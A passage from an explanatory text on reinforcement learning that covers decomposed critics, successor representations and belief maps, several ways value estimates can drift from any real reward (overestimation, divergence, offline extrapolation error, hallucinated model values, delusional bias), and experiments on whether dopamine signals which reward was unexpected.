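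People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw only the game (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.086). But only the combination produced a significant improvement over the game alone, so the study doesn't show that the bars are enough by themselves.

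The bars did reveal that the agent predicted large losses from damage to friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. This wasn't apparent from its behaviour, because it seemed never to attack a friendly fort if it had another choice. Anderson and colleagues traced the prediction to Sarsa. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random to explore, so its values included the losses expected from future accidents of this kind. It stopped exploring after training, but the values stayed the same. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars.

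The explanations were less useful for predicting the agent's next move. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next and didn't improve over time in any group. At some decisions, no group did better than guessing. At three others, the people who saw both explanations did worst and the people who saw only the game did best. The group with both explanations also needed more extra time than the two explanations added separately, and it ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A complete breakdown can evidently be too much to take in, at least with eight minutes for most decisions. The game was much simpler than commercial strategy games, so the results may not carry over to them.

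### Learning which places lie ahead

A critic can also split its values by place, if the agent learns the successor matrix. The earlier calculation of this matrix used the probabilities of moving between states, but the agent can learn it from experience with a TD rule:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

Here M(s,·) is the matrix row for state s. It lists the expected discounted visits to every state. The row 1ₛ has a 1 for s and 0 everywhere else, because the agent has just visited s. The update is the TD(0) rule with 1ₛ in place of the reward. Dayan introduced the idea in 1993 and called it the successor representation.

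With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the row for S in the corridor develops like this:

| After episode | Visits to S | Visits to the middle state | Visits to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 | 0.253 |
| True value | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The last column is the same as TD(0)'s estimates for S, because G gives the only reward, which is 1. The agent has learned the same value as before, but the matrix also records that all of it comes from G. If the reward at G changes, the agent can recalculate every value at once by multiplying the matrix by the new rewards. As with reward weights, this works only while the policy stays the same.

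Separate lists of food rewards and water rewards would add the types to this record. The lists are short, so this costs little.

Successor features replace the list of places with features, which are quantities the designer chooses to count. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of their expected discounted totals. Features that count food and water give the decomposed critic, and features that mark one state each give the successor matrix. In between, a designer could use a few features such as "in the kitchen" or "holding the key". MacGlashan and colleagues note the mathematical resemblance to their own method and say that researchers have mainly studied successor features as a way to transfer what an agent has learned to new tasks.

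### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues use a similar record to explain Q-learning, since the outcomes an agent expects can be impossible to recover from its Q-values. Their belief map, H(s,a), lists how often the agent expects to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the matching belief map with the same learning rate and next action. The map doesn't affect the agent's choices.

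They prove by induction that multiplying the map by the rewards gives exactly the stored Q-value at every moment of training. If the Q-values and the map both start at zero, the equality holds at the start. Each update then combines the old entry, the latest step and the next state's entry in the same proportions for both, so the equality still holds. The proof assumes that the Q-values and the map are stored in tables and that each state and action has a fixed reward.

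This makes the map a record of what the agent has learned, including mistakes like the overestimated risk of going over 21 in blackjack.

The exact match depends on the starting values. Suppose the map's entry for visiting G from G starts at 0.4, and the Q-value for leaving G starts at 0. After one walk with α = 0.5, the entry is 0.7 and the Q-value is 0.5. After two walks, they are 0.85 and 0.75. The gap halves with each walk, and a map stored in a table still converges to the correct visits. Until it does, part of the map comes from its starting values rather than the agent's experience.

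Neural networks normally start with random weights, so the map and the Q-values don't match from the beginning and the proof doesn't apply. The gap also isn't guaranteed to close in the same way, because separate networks produce the map and the Q-values, and each makes its own errors. Yau and colleagues found the networks' maps informative in practice, but warn that the maps could misrepresent an agent's intention.

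In a simulated taxi task, the belief maps for the two best actions in one state showed two different routes that were equally good. In another state, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi stuck where it was.

Belief maps take a lot of memory. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so a table of Q-values has 3,000 entries and the full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million. For a pole-balancing task with 162 states and 2 actions, the belief network had 648 outputs, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a small set of concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess, which would make the method similar to successor features.

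### What each design records and costs

The table compares these designs and temporal reward decomposition, which Towers and colleagues used to predict when rewards arrive. Memory is the number of values stored for each state and action.

| Design | Records | Memory | Fixed in advance | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar critic | Total only | 1 | The reward | The baseline |
| Decomposed critic, shared next action | Type | One per type | List of types | None in a table; SAC needed two corrections |
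| Decomposed critic, separate maxima | Type, but can count rewards the agent can't combine | One per type | List of types | Can learn quickly, but can also get stuck |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Time | One per time step listed | Number of steps | Slightly higher Atari scores after extra training |
| Belief map | Place and action | One per state and action | States, or groups of similar states | None, as the agent doesn't use it to choose |
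| Successor features | Whatever the features count | One per feature | List of features | Exact only if the features add up to the reward |

An agent could combine them, but the memory multiplies. Splitting the taxi's belief maps over 20 time steps would take 180 million entries.

Splitting by type takes far fewer resources, but someone has to know the types before training starts. Many simulated tasks already add up several reward terms, so MacGlashan and colleagues only had to expose them. But a reward function learned from people's choices usually outputs a single number, which has no separate terms to expose. Van Seijen and colleagues also point out that any reward can be divided in infinitely many ways, even if it already has separate terms. The reward of 1 in the food corridor could be 1 unit of food, or 3 points for finishing minus 2 for effort. The components would add up correctly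 in both cases, so a designer can't use the sum to check whether the labels are sensible.

### Each component is still a single number

A decomposed critic loses the source within each type just as a scalar critic does. The designer can split food further, by exit or by meal, and van Seijen and colleagues even used one value for each position in the game. But every component is still an average over paths and a discounted sum over time.

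Keeping the components also doesn't change what the agent does if it acts only on their sum. A tabular agent with a decomposed critic, whose components are all updated using the same next action, has the same total Q-values as a scalar agent at every step, provided both start with the same totals and make the same random choices during exploration. The two agents therefore take the same actions and have the same experiences.

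If food in the food corridor stops counting as reward and nobody changes the weights, this agent makes five unrewarded walks before it takes the side exit, just as the scalar agent does. It switches at once only if something sets the weight on food to zero. The designer could do this, or a part of the agent that tracks its needs could, as in the Reward Bases model of dopamine.

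## Can a state hold value that no reward supports?

A state can hold phantom value, which is estimated value that no obtainable reward supports. In the food corridor, the agent's values lasted for a few walks after the food was gone, but they originally came from a real reward. TD learning can also give a state a high value that no reward ever supported, because it corrects each estimate mainly by comparing it with other estimates.

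### A loop without rewards

The simplest example is a single state, L, whose only action leads back to L for no reward. Its true value is 0. Suppose its estimate starts at 1, perhaps because the designer set every value to 1 before training. Each TD(0) update then gives

V(L) ← V(L) + α[0 + γV(L) − V(L)] = [1 − α(1 − γ)]V(L)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, every update keeps 99.9% of the value, so halving it takes about 693 updates. An agent that updated towards the actual return of 0 would keep 90% each time and need about 7. (The loop never ends, so someone would have to stop the agent and count the return as 0.)

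| Discount factor γ | Share kept by each TD(0) update | TD(0) updates to halve the value | Updates to halve it with the actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 69 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 693 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 99.99% | 6,931 | 7 |
| 1 | 100% | Never | 7 |

At γ = 1, the target equals the estimate, so the TD error is 0 and the value never falls.

Even at γ = 0.99, the mistake is hard to notice. A value of 1 at L implies a reward of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 per step. The actual reward is 0, so the TD error is only −0.01, which would be lost in the normal variation of a task with rewards of around 1.

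Value that no reward supports can still change what the agent does. Suppose L also has an exit with a reward of 0.5, and the agent already has the right value for taking that exit. If the agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value, it goes round the loop about 693 times before it leaves.

A wrong starting value in a corridor disappears much faster because the target for the last state is only the reward for leaving, with no estimate in it. Once that state's value is right, the correction spreads backwards. L has no such target, but a longer n-step return helps. With 100 steps, L's value halves in about 11 updates.

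### Picking the highest of several noisy estimates

Somebody gave L the wrong value at the start. Q-learning can produce a wrong value by itself, because its target uses the largest estimated Q-value in the next state. Suppose ten actions there are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. Q-learning discounts this value and passes it back to earlier states as if it were future reward.

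Thrun and Schwartz described this bias in 1993 and blamed function approximators that were too inflexible. Later work blamed randomness in the environment. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that any source of error will do. If the errors in a state add up to zero but aren't all zero, at least one must be positive, so when the actions are equally good the largest estimate is too high. With ten actions and a mean squared error of 1, it is too high by at least 1/3. (This minimum occurs when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low.)

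They also demonstrated the bias without any randomness. They took ten equally good actions and fitted a separate curve to each action's exact values at a sample of states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. A more flexible curve passed through all its samples but overestimated even more between them.

If all values were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions. In practice the errors differ from state to state, and bootstrapping spreads them and can make them much larger. Suppose picking the highest estimate overstates the value by 0.1 at every step round a loop with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop's value settles where V = 0.99(V + 0.1), so V = 9.9.

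To see whether this happened in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues tested a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, on Atari games. They compared its predictions with the discounted rewards that its best policies collected. The predictions were consistently too high in the six games they show. In two of those games, the predictions were extremely high, and the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

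Their remedy, Double DQN, adapts double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010. In double Q-learning, the agent keeps two sets of estimates, picks the best action using one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the example with ten actions, the action most overestimated in the first set has an average error of 0 in the second, as long as the errors are independent, so the target is right on average. Double DQN uses an older copy of the same network for the second set, so the two sets aren't fully independent. It still brought predictions much closer to the actual returns and raised scores in several games.

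Later methods estimate values more conservatively. TD3, an actor–critic method from 2018, uses the lower of two critics' estimates, as SAC does. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several others that average a group of estimates or discard the highest ones.

When a decomposed critic takes the maximum of each component separately, those maxima also add up to more reward than the agent can get, even if every component is exact.

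### Growth when every reward is zero

Values can also grow without noise, without a choice between actions and without any reward at all. Suppose an agent stores a single weight, w, and estimates the value of state J as w and the value of state K as 2w. J leads to K and K leads out, for no reward. Both true values are 0, and w = 0 would be exactly right. But an update on the step from J to K gives

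w ← w + α[0 + γ2w − w] = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% with each update. If it starts at 1, it passes 10,000 within 100 updates. Each update raises J's estimate toward K's, but it raises K's estimate twice as much.

This can't happen if the agent leaves K as often as it leaves J. An update on the step out of K has a target of 0 and shrinks w by 40%, while an update on the step out of J grows it by only 9.8%. The growth therefore requires training data that contain the step out of J far more often than the step out of K. It also requires the shared weight, because a table would store the two values separately, and bootstrapping, because the actual return is 0.

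Researchers use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from another policy's data (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019, *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*). The best-known example is Baird's counterexample from 1995. Its usual version has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The estimated value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states, and the estimate for the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. The agent evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but it updates all seven equally often.

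Suppose the first six states all have the same positive TD error, δ. Updating each of them once raises their own estimates by 10αδ and the seventh state's estimate by 12αδ, so their target rises faster than they do. The seventh state's own update lowers its estimate only slightly, because under this policy the state leads back to itself for no reward, just like L, and with γ = 0.99 the size of its TD error is only 1% of its estimated value. The estimates grow without limit, even though setting every weight to zero would make them all correct.

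### Actions nobody has tried

The mismatch between policy and data is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent can't act and learns from a fixed dataset that someone else collected, such as hospital records or robot logs.

Suppose an agent learns from a log of walks through the food corridor, all of which went straight ahead. Its table also has an entry for climbing out of a window at M, which started at 5 and which no walk in the log ever tried. Since Q-learning uses the highest value at M, the value of walking on from S settles at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0.81, and adding more of the same walks to the log would not change that.

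Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset learns the best policy's values for a different environment. In that environment, every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting Q-value, which is the agent's initial guess.

A neural network estimates the values of untried actions from the actions in the data, so those values don't stay where they started. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. The estimates can be too low or too high, but an agent that looks for the highest value will tend to find the overestimates.

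In one experiment with a simulated one-legged robot, two agents used the same actor–critic method and learned from the same experience, but only one of them controlled the robot. The agent that didn't act performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other agent's remained stable. Another agent, trained on a million steps from an expert, soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn.

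Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same pattern in a simulated running robot. When they trained SAC on expert data, its returns were negative but its Q-values were large and positive. More data of the same kind did not help. In their analysis, the error in a state's value can be as large as the new error made there plus γ times the worst error in the next state. With γ = 0.99, an error repeated at every step can build up to 100 times its size.

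An agent that can act would soon correct the window's value of 5, because the high value would lead it to climb out, get nothing and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can be useful to such an agent, because they send it to places it knows little about. An offline agent also chooses the window when it computes its targets, but it never climbs out, so it gets no experience that would lower the value.

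The usual remedy is to keep the agent away from actions that are missing from the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a second network to propose actions like those in the dataset, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Kumar and colleagues consider this too strict, since an agent that stays close to random behaviour will also behave randomly. Their method, BEAR, tries to allow any action whose probability under the data-collecting policy exceeded a small threshold. BEAR did better than BCQ when the data came from a mediocre policy.

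### When an update raises its own target

Extrapolation error explains why an offline agent's values are wrong, but not why they sometimes grow without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, attribute this growth to "self-excitation". When a network raises its estimate for an action in the data, it also changes its estimates for other actions, including the untried one used to compute the target. If the discounted target rises by more than the estimate, the TD error grows, and the next update raises both again. Achiam and colleagues had described a similar feedback loop in 2019.

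J and K are a small example. Each update that raises J's estimate by 1 raises K's by 2, so J's discounted target rises by 2γ. At γ = 0.99, the target rises by 2γ − 1 = 0.98 more than the estimate, so the error grows.

Yue and colleagues make the same comparison for a whole dataset:

growth matrix = γG(next, data) − G(data, data)

"Data" stands for all the state–action pairs in the dataset, and "next" stands for the states that follow them, each paired with the action the policy would take there. G measures how much training on one pair changes the network's estimate for another. The eigenvalues of the growth matrix are the rates at which different patterns of error grow or shrink. Training diverges if the largest eigenvalue is positive.

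In experiments with different discount factors, a positive eigenvalue correctly indicated which runs would diverge. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory also predicts when the network will collapse, because the inverse of the error's size should fall in a straight line and reach zero at that moment. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run, and it reached zero at step 605. When they continued training, the network's outputs and weights stopped being valid numbers at that step.

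The fault arises because an ordinary network's output is nearly linear far from its training data, so a small change near the data becomes a large change further out. In a two-dimensional illustration, changing the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. The policy's actions also tend to drift to the extremes of the allowed range, where this effect is strongest.

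Yue and colleagues' remedy is LayerNorm, an existing technique that rescales the signals within each layer of a network to a standard size. With LayerNorm, training at one point affects that point most and more distant points less. It also stopped the divergence in Baird's counterexample. Weight decay and dropout, two other common regularization methods, helped little in the robot task where Yue and colleagues compared them.

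LayerNorm helped most when data were scarce. Across nine robot datasets cut down to 1% of their transitions, it raised one method's total score from 50 to 300 and another's from 70 to 228. With the full datasets, it hardly changed the scores. In a maze task, the agent's values diverged when Yue and colleagues held it only loosely to the actions in the data, but when they held it too tightly, it copied poor behaviour and never got out of the maze. LayerNorm let them use the loose constraint without divergence.

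The theory assumes that the policy's choices and the matrix eventually settle, which Yue and colleagues observed in their experiments but couldn't explain. It also doesn't cover agents that keep collecting data, although LayerNorm worked well for SAC in two tasks of that kind. Stopping a value from growing doesn't make it correct either, since L's value at γ = 1 is stable but wrong.

### States that exist only in the model

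Acting doesn't correct a phantom value if it belongs to a state the agent can't visit. This can happen in Dyna, a family of methods dating from 1990 in which the agent learns a world model and updates its values from simulated steps as well as real ones. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) point out that a faulty model can predict a move into a state that doesn't exist. No real experience updates the value of such a state, which they call a hallucinated value, but simulated steps can carry it back to real states.

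One experiment tested the idea in a grid surrounded by a border that the agent couldn't enter. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre, and all values started at 1. Its model was perfect except that it predicted the agent could step into the border. With three kinds of planning, states near the border gained high values and the agent kept walking towards it.

Two other kinds of planning worked much better, because they updated values only towards those of real states. In both, the model starts from a state the agent has visited and predicts what could have come before it, and the agent updates the earlier state towards the value of the real one. If the earlier state doesn't exist, the update does little harm, since no real state takes its value from it. The better of the two extended each backward simulation over several steps and updated every simulated state towards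 the real state where it started, so it could spread a reward quickly through the grid. One of the three failed methods also simulated backwards over several steps, but it updated each state towards the one simulated just before it. If a simulation left the grid and came back in, a real state could then take its value from one that didn't exist.

Because this grid was designed to cause problems, Aminmansour and colleagues also tested the methods on three standard tasks with models learned from data. In two of them, the three methods that had failed on the grid did worse than Q-learning without planning. In the third, pole balancing, two of the three did better than Q-learning. The method that had done best on the grid did well in all three tasks. The results fit the explanation, but hallucinated values are hard to measure directly outside a purpose-built grid, and updating over several steps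 has other advantages.

Aminmansour and colleagues let the model keep learning, so the agent could correct it after walking into the wall. This improved some of the methods, but most of the failures remained. A model can get better in one area while getting worse in another. A hallucinated low value is even harder to correct, because the agent avoids the place and never collects the experience that would show the mistake.

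### Choices that can't go together

Some phantom value comes from a real reward that the agent can't reach. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018). Q-learning picks the best action in each next state separately. If the agent's function approximator can't represent all those choices at once, the resulting value is that of a policy the agent can't follow.

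The example has four states in a row and no discounting. Going forward through all four earns 2 at the end. Stopping in the first state earns 0.3, with a 10% chance of jumping to the last state, and stopping anywhere else earns nothing. One of the approximator's two weights, w, sets the Q-value of going forward to 0.8w in the second state and −w in the third, while stopping in either has a Q-value of 0. The agent therefore goes forward in the second state only if w is positive and in the third only if w is negative, so it can never go forward through all four states.

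The best policy the agent can represent is to stop in the first state and go forward if it lands in the last one. This policy is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, but Q-learning doesn't find it. A high value for going forward in the third state requires a negative w, but passing that value back to the second state pushes w up. The updates settle on a compromise, with w at about −0.235. Going forward in the last state then has an estimated value of only 0.235, although it earns 2, so the agent stops there and its policy is worth 0.3.

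With a different training order, the same conflict produces an overestimate. If the agent learns about the last state first and works backwards in batches, it assigns a value of 2 to going forward from the first state, more than any policy it can represent would earn.

Neither more data nor double Q-learning would help, since the problem isn't noise. Lu and colleagues instead store several candidate values for each action, along with the choices each value depends on. The agent drops a candidate when new choices conflict with the choices stored with it. This is a kind of provenance, although it records the agent's own later choices and not the rewards. Lu and colleagues prove that the method removes the bias completely, but it keeps its values in a table, so it is impractical for large tasks.

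*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version for neural networks that needs less computation. It records the action that each earlier target assumed and penalises the network if it now ranks another action higher. It also trains several networks based on different sets of choices. This improved Q-learning in a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice, but the evidence is indirect because the penalty could also help in other ways.

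*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) shows that similar problems can arise without bootstrapping. When an agent alternates between estimating a policy's values and switching to the actions that look best, it can miss a good policy that it is able to represent, or switch back and forth between policies forever, even if it learns from full Monte Carlo returns.

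### One reward counted many times

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues described a feedback loop that starts from a real reward. DQN-style networks usually share most of their layers among all actions and have a separate output for each one. When an action earns a reward, the network also raises that action's value in similar states, including the next state. The same action is then more likely to have the highest value there. If it does, the next target includes its raised value, and the estimate goes up again.

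If the agent keeps replaying the same step and the same action keeps winning, the value approaches

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 100, as if the agent could collect the reward again on every later step. If it can collect the reward only once, 99 of the 100 is phantom value. Chen and colleagues say that the loop needs a positive reward to start, so unlike the growth in Baird's counterexample, it inflates an existing reward and has an upper limit.

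As evidence, they counted how often the best-looking next action matched the one just taken in the Atari game *Alien*. With 18 actions and samples of 32 steps, chance would give fewer than two matches per sample, and the counts were consistently higher. However, *Alien* takes place in a maze, where it often makes sense to keep going in the same direction. The counts therefore fit the explanation but don't show how much of the value has no reward behind it. Their algorithm limits this amplification and performed competitively on two sets of games, but it also changes the training in other ways.

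### How current agents limit the problem

Current agents usually combine several of these remedies. Many also use a target network, the older copy of the network that Double DQN uses to evaluate the chosen action. The program computes targets from this copy and updates it only occasionally or a little at a time. Achiam and colleagues suspect that target networks, double Q-learning and n-step returns work mainly by slowing the spread of bad values, which leaves time for new experience to correct them.

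Refreshing the targets less often can also preserve an existing value that no reward supports. If L's targets come from a fixed copy of the value estimates, L's value can fall by at most 1% before the next refresh when γ = 0.99. With a refresh every 10,000 steps, the value would take at least 690,000 steps to halve.

The simplest check is to run the policy and compare its returns with the values the agent predicted, as van Hasselt and colleagues did on the Atari games. The first run would show that L's value of 1 is wrong. An offline agent can't be checked this way from its dataset alone, because the returns in the dataset came from a different policy.

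## Does dopamine signal only how much reward was unexpected, or also which reward?

The best-known theory of what dopamine does in the brain is that it signals the TD error. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others, and most of these neurons lie in two small areas of the midbrain. If they all signal the same TD error, an animal that learned only from them would, like the corridor agent, store how much a state is worth but not what it leads to. Since about 2017, experimenters have reported dopamine responses that don't fit this theory, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of it has to change.

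### The classical account

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski published the theory in 1996, and in 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that it closely matched recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. Diederen and Fletcher (2020) describe the pattern in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*. The neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a picture had regularly come before the juice, they responded to the picture and no longer to the juice. If the picture appeared and no juice followed, they fired less than usual.

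The TD error gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the monkey has learned that the picture predicts it, and the delay is too short for discounting to matter. When the picture appears without warning, the expected return jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, it is 0 − 1 = −1. Neuroscientists call this signal the reward prediction error.

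Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call it one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, although only 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the original experiments behaved this way. Causal evidence also comes from an experiment on an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because it already expects the food. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues found that activating dopamine neurons made rats learn about the added cue anyway.

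In the classical account, the dopamine signal contains only an amount. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) describes it as reflecting a reward's subjective value, which puts food, drink and money on one scale. If an animal expects one reward and gets a different one that it likes equally well, the error is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, as it was for the agent moved from the food corridor to the mixed one. So there should be no identity prediction error, meaning a response to such a swap.

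### Swapping one flavour for another

Takahashi and colleagues reported in 2017 that dopamine neurons in rats also respond to unexpected changes in which reward arrives. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, ran a variant of the 2017 task. Ten rats smelled an odour that indicated whether to go to the left or right well, where they got one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. The experimenters sometimes changed the number of drops without warning. Sometimes they kept the number the same and changed the flavour of either all three drops or only the second.

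The rats seemed to like both flavours equally. They responded faster for three drops, but equally fast for grape and punch, and they drank similar amounts of each in a separate test. Stalnaker and colleagues recorded 30 neurons that were probably dopaminergic, judging by the shape of their electrical signals and their response to reward. These neurons fired less when drops were missing and more when extra drops arrived, as the classical account predicts, but they also fired more when the flavour changed.

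The neurons that responded most to a switch from punch to grape also tended to respond most to the reverse switch. A hidden preference for one flavour, the obvious alternative explanation, predicts a different pattern. If a rat preferred grape, a neuron should fire more when punch changed to grape and less when grape changed to punch, just as the neurons fired more for extra drops and less for missing ones.

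The same result could also mean that the neurons respond to any surprise. On average they fired about equally for both flavours, so someone who saw only the average could tell that the drop was unexpected but not which flavour it was.

Stalnaker and colleagues therefore looked at the pattern across neurons. For each flavour, they worked out which of the 30 neurons fired more and which fired less just after a switch. They then checked which pattern each trial they had left out of this step resembled more. This identified the flavour better than chance, but only for drops whose flavour had changed and only in the early trials after the change. By the last ten trials of a block, accuracy had fallen to chance although the rat was still tasting the same drink, so the pattern depended on the flavour being unexpected.

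This is the best evidence that dopamine neurons convey which reward was unexpected, but it has weaknesses. The 30 neurons came from seven rats over many sessions, and the researchers pooled them afterwards. If individual rats slightly preferred one flavour, their neurons would also respond a little differently to the two switches until the rats had learned the new flavour, which the analysis could detect. The behavioural tests found no such preferences but could have missed small ones. The experiment also can't show whether the pattern represents the flavour that arrived or the one that was missing, because every switch involved both.

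### Swapping odours in people

Howard and Kahnt (2018), in *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, scanned people's brains while abstract symbols predicted food odours. Midbrain activity increased when a savoury odour replaced an equally pleasant sweet one. The responses to these swaps correlated with the responses to changes in value, which suggests a common origin. Stalnaker and colleagues later reanalysed the scans of 23 people and identified the unexpected odour from the pattern of midbrain activity in about 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. On later trials, when people knew what to expect, accuracy fell to chance.

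Suarez, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Sensory prediction errors in the human midbrain signal identity violations*, asked whether a bigger change produces a bigger error. They gave 19 hungry people two sweet and two savoury odours that each person found about equally pleasant. Each of two symbols predicted one of the odours, and after four to six presentations the odour changed without warning. Sometimes a sweet odour replaced the other sweet one, and sometimes a savoury odour replaced a sweet one. People rated the change from sweet to savoury as much larger, but they learned the new pairing after one trial in both cases.

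Midbrain activity rose by about the same amount after both kinds of change (p = 0.94 for the difference). The analysis controlled for remaining differences in how pleasant each person found the odours. Suarez and colleagues conclude that the brain compares the odours as separate items, without measuring how alike they smell. The result was less clear when they replaced the two categories with each person's own similarity ratings, because the two versions of the error they were comparing were correlated at 0.93.

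Brain scans are weaker evidence about dopamine than recordings from neurons. The scans measure changes in blood oxygen, and as Diederen and Fletcher point out, dopamine neurons make up only part of the midbrain areas scanned.

### A study that found no identity errors

*Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* (2016) reports a different result. In rats that performed a sequence of actions to earn orange-flavoured sugar water, dopamine responded to an unexpected change in the reward's value but not in its identity. The study measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a major target of midbrain dopamine neurons, using voltammetry, which detects dopamine chemically through a fine electrode. The researchers tested in a separate group of rats how much they liked the alternative rewards, which included grape-flavoured sugar water of the same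 strength, and whether they could tell them apart.

Voltammetry measures the total dopamine released near the electrode, so it would miss a pattern that exists only across individual neurons. But the neurons that Stalnaker and colleagues recorded also fired more on average, which should raise the total. The location doesn't explain the difference either, since later experiments found prediction errors about neutral sounds in the same part of the brain. The conflict is unresolved, though the tasks differed in many ways and dopamine release doesn't always follow the firing of the neurons that produce it.

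### Errors about cues that predict no reward

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, played rats four sounds in pairs without giving any reward. A was always followed by B, and C by D. As the sounds played, the researchers measured dopamine with a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it.

At first, all four sounds caused a burst of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The bursts shrank as the sounds became familiar, but those for B and D, which the rats could now predict, shrank faster and further. The first group had 14 rats. Two smaller groups, of five and six rats, had the same training followed by an unannounced change:

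| Stage | Order of the sounds | Dopamine response to B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A then B, C then D | Shrinks faster than the response to A and C |
| Order reversed | B then A, D then C | Returns at once |
| Partners swapped | A then D, C then B | Rises again, but more slowly |

Reversing the order rules out novelty as the whole explanation, because the rats had heard every sound equally often. Swapping the partners rules out the idea that rats lose interest in whichever sound comes second, because the response to B and D increased even though they still came second. This result comes from only six rats, and the increase was barely significant (p = 0.047). It also developed over one to three seconds, whereas the other responses peaked within a second.

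The sounds may have had some hidden value, since rats might find any sound interesting or might have learned before the experiment that noises often come before food. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to A should then have grown, but it shrank. If each sound is worth 1 and there is little discounting, the error at A starts at 1 and approaches 2 as the rat learns that another valuable sound follows. This reply isn't decisive, because a sound could lose interest with familiarity faster than it gains predictive value. Hidden value is a weaker explanation for the responses to the swapped partners, B and D, which both rose. If B and D are worth the same, swapping them gives no value error, and if they aren't, one response should rise and the other fall.

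Another suggestion is that dopamine tracks salience, or how strongly something attracts attention. Schultz argued in 2013 that salience has only a limited effect on dopamine neurons once experimenters control for other explanations. Costa and colleagues accept that their results fit a broad definition of salience that includes being unexpected. But a sound can be unexpected in this way only if the brain has predicted a particular sound, so most of their claim would hold even if this version of the objection were correct.

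After the pairing stage, the first group learned that B leads to food and D doesn't. During this training, dopamine showed ordinary reward prediction errors at the same recording sites. In a final test, untreated rats looked for food more often when they heard A than when they heard C, so they had evidently put together "A leads to B" and "B leads to food". Yet dopamine release was the same for A and C, which Costa and colleagues hadn't expected. An earlier study of firing in dopamine neurons had found a stronger response to A, and the team could only speculate about why release didn't show it.

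### Does a burst of dopamine give a cue value?

All these experiments measured dopamine without controlling it. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) made rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, then used light to switch them on for one second at a time. If a burst works as a TD error, the cue just before it should gain stored value.

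Sharpe and colleagues measured stored value by counting how often rats pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rats normally keep pressing for a cue that used to predict food even after the food has lost its appeal, so researchers take the pressing as a sign of value that doesn't depend on expecting a particular food. Sharpe and colleagues tested for that expectation by measuring how long the rats waited at the food port when they heard the cue.

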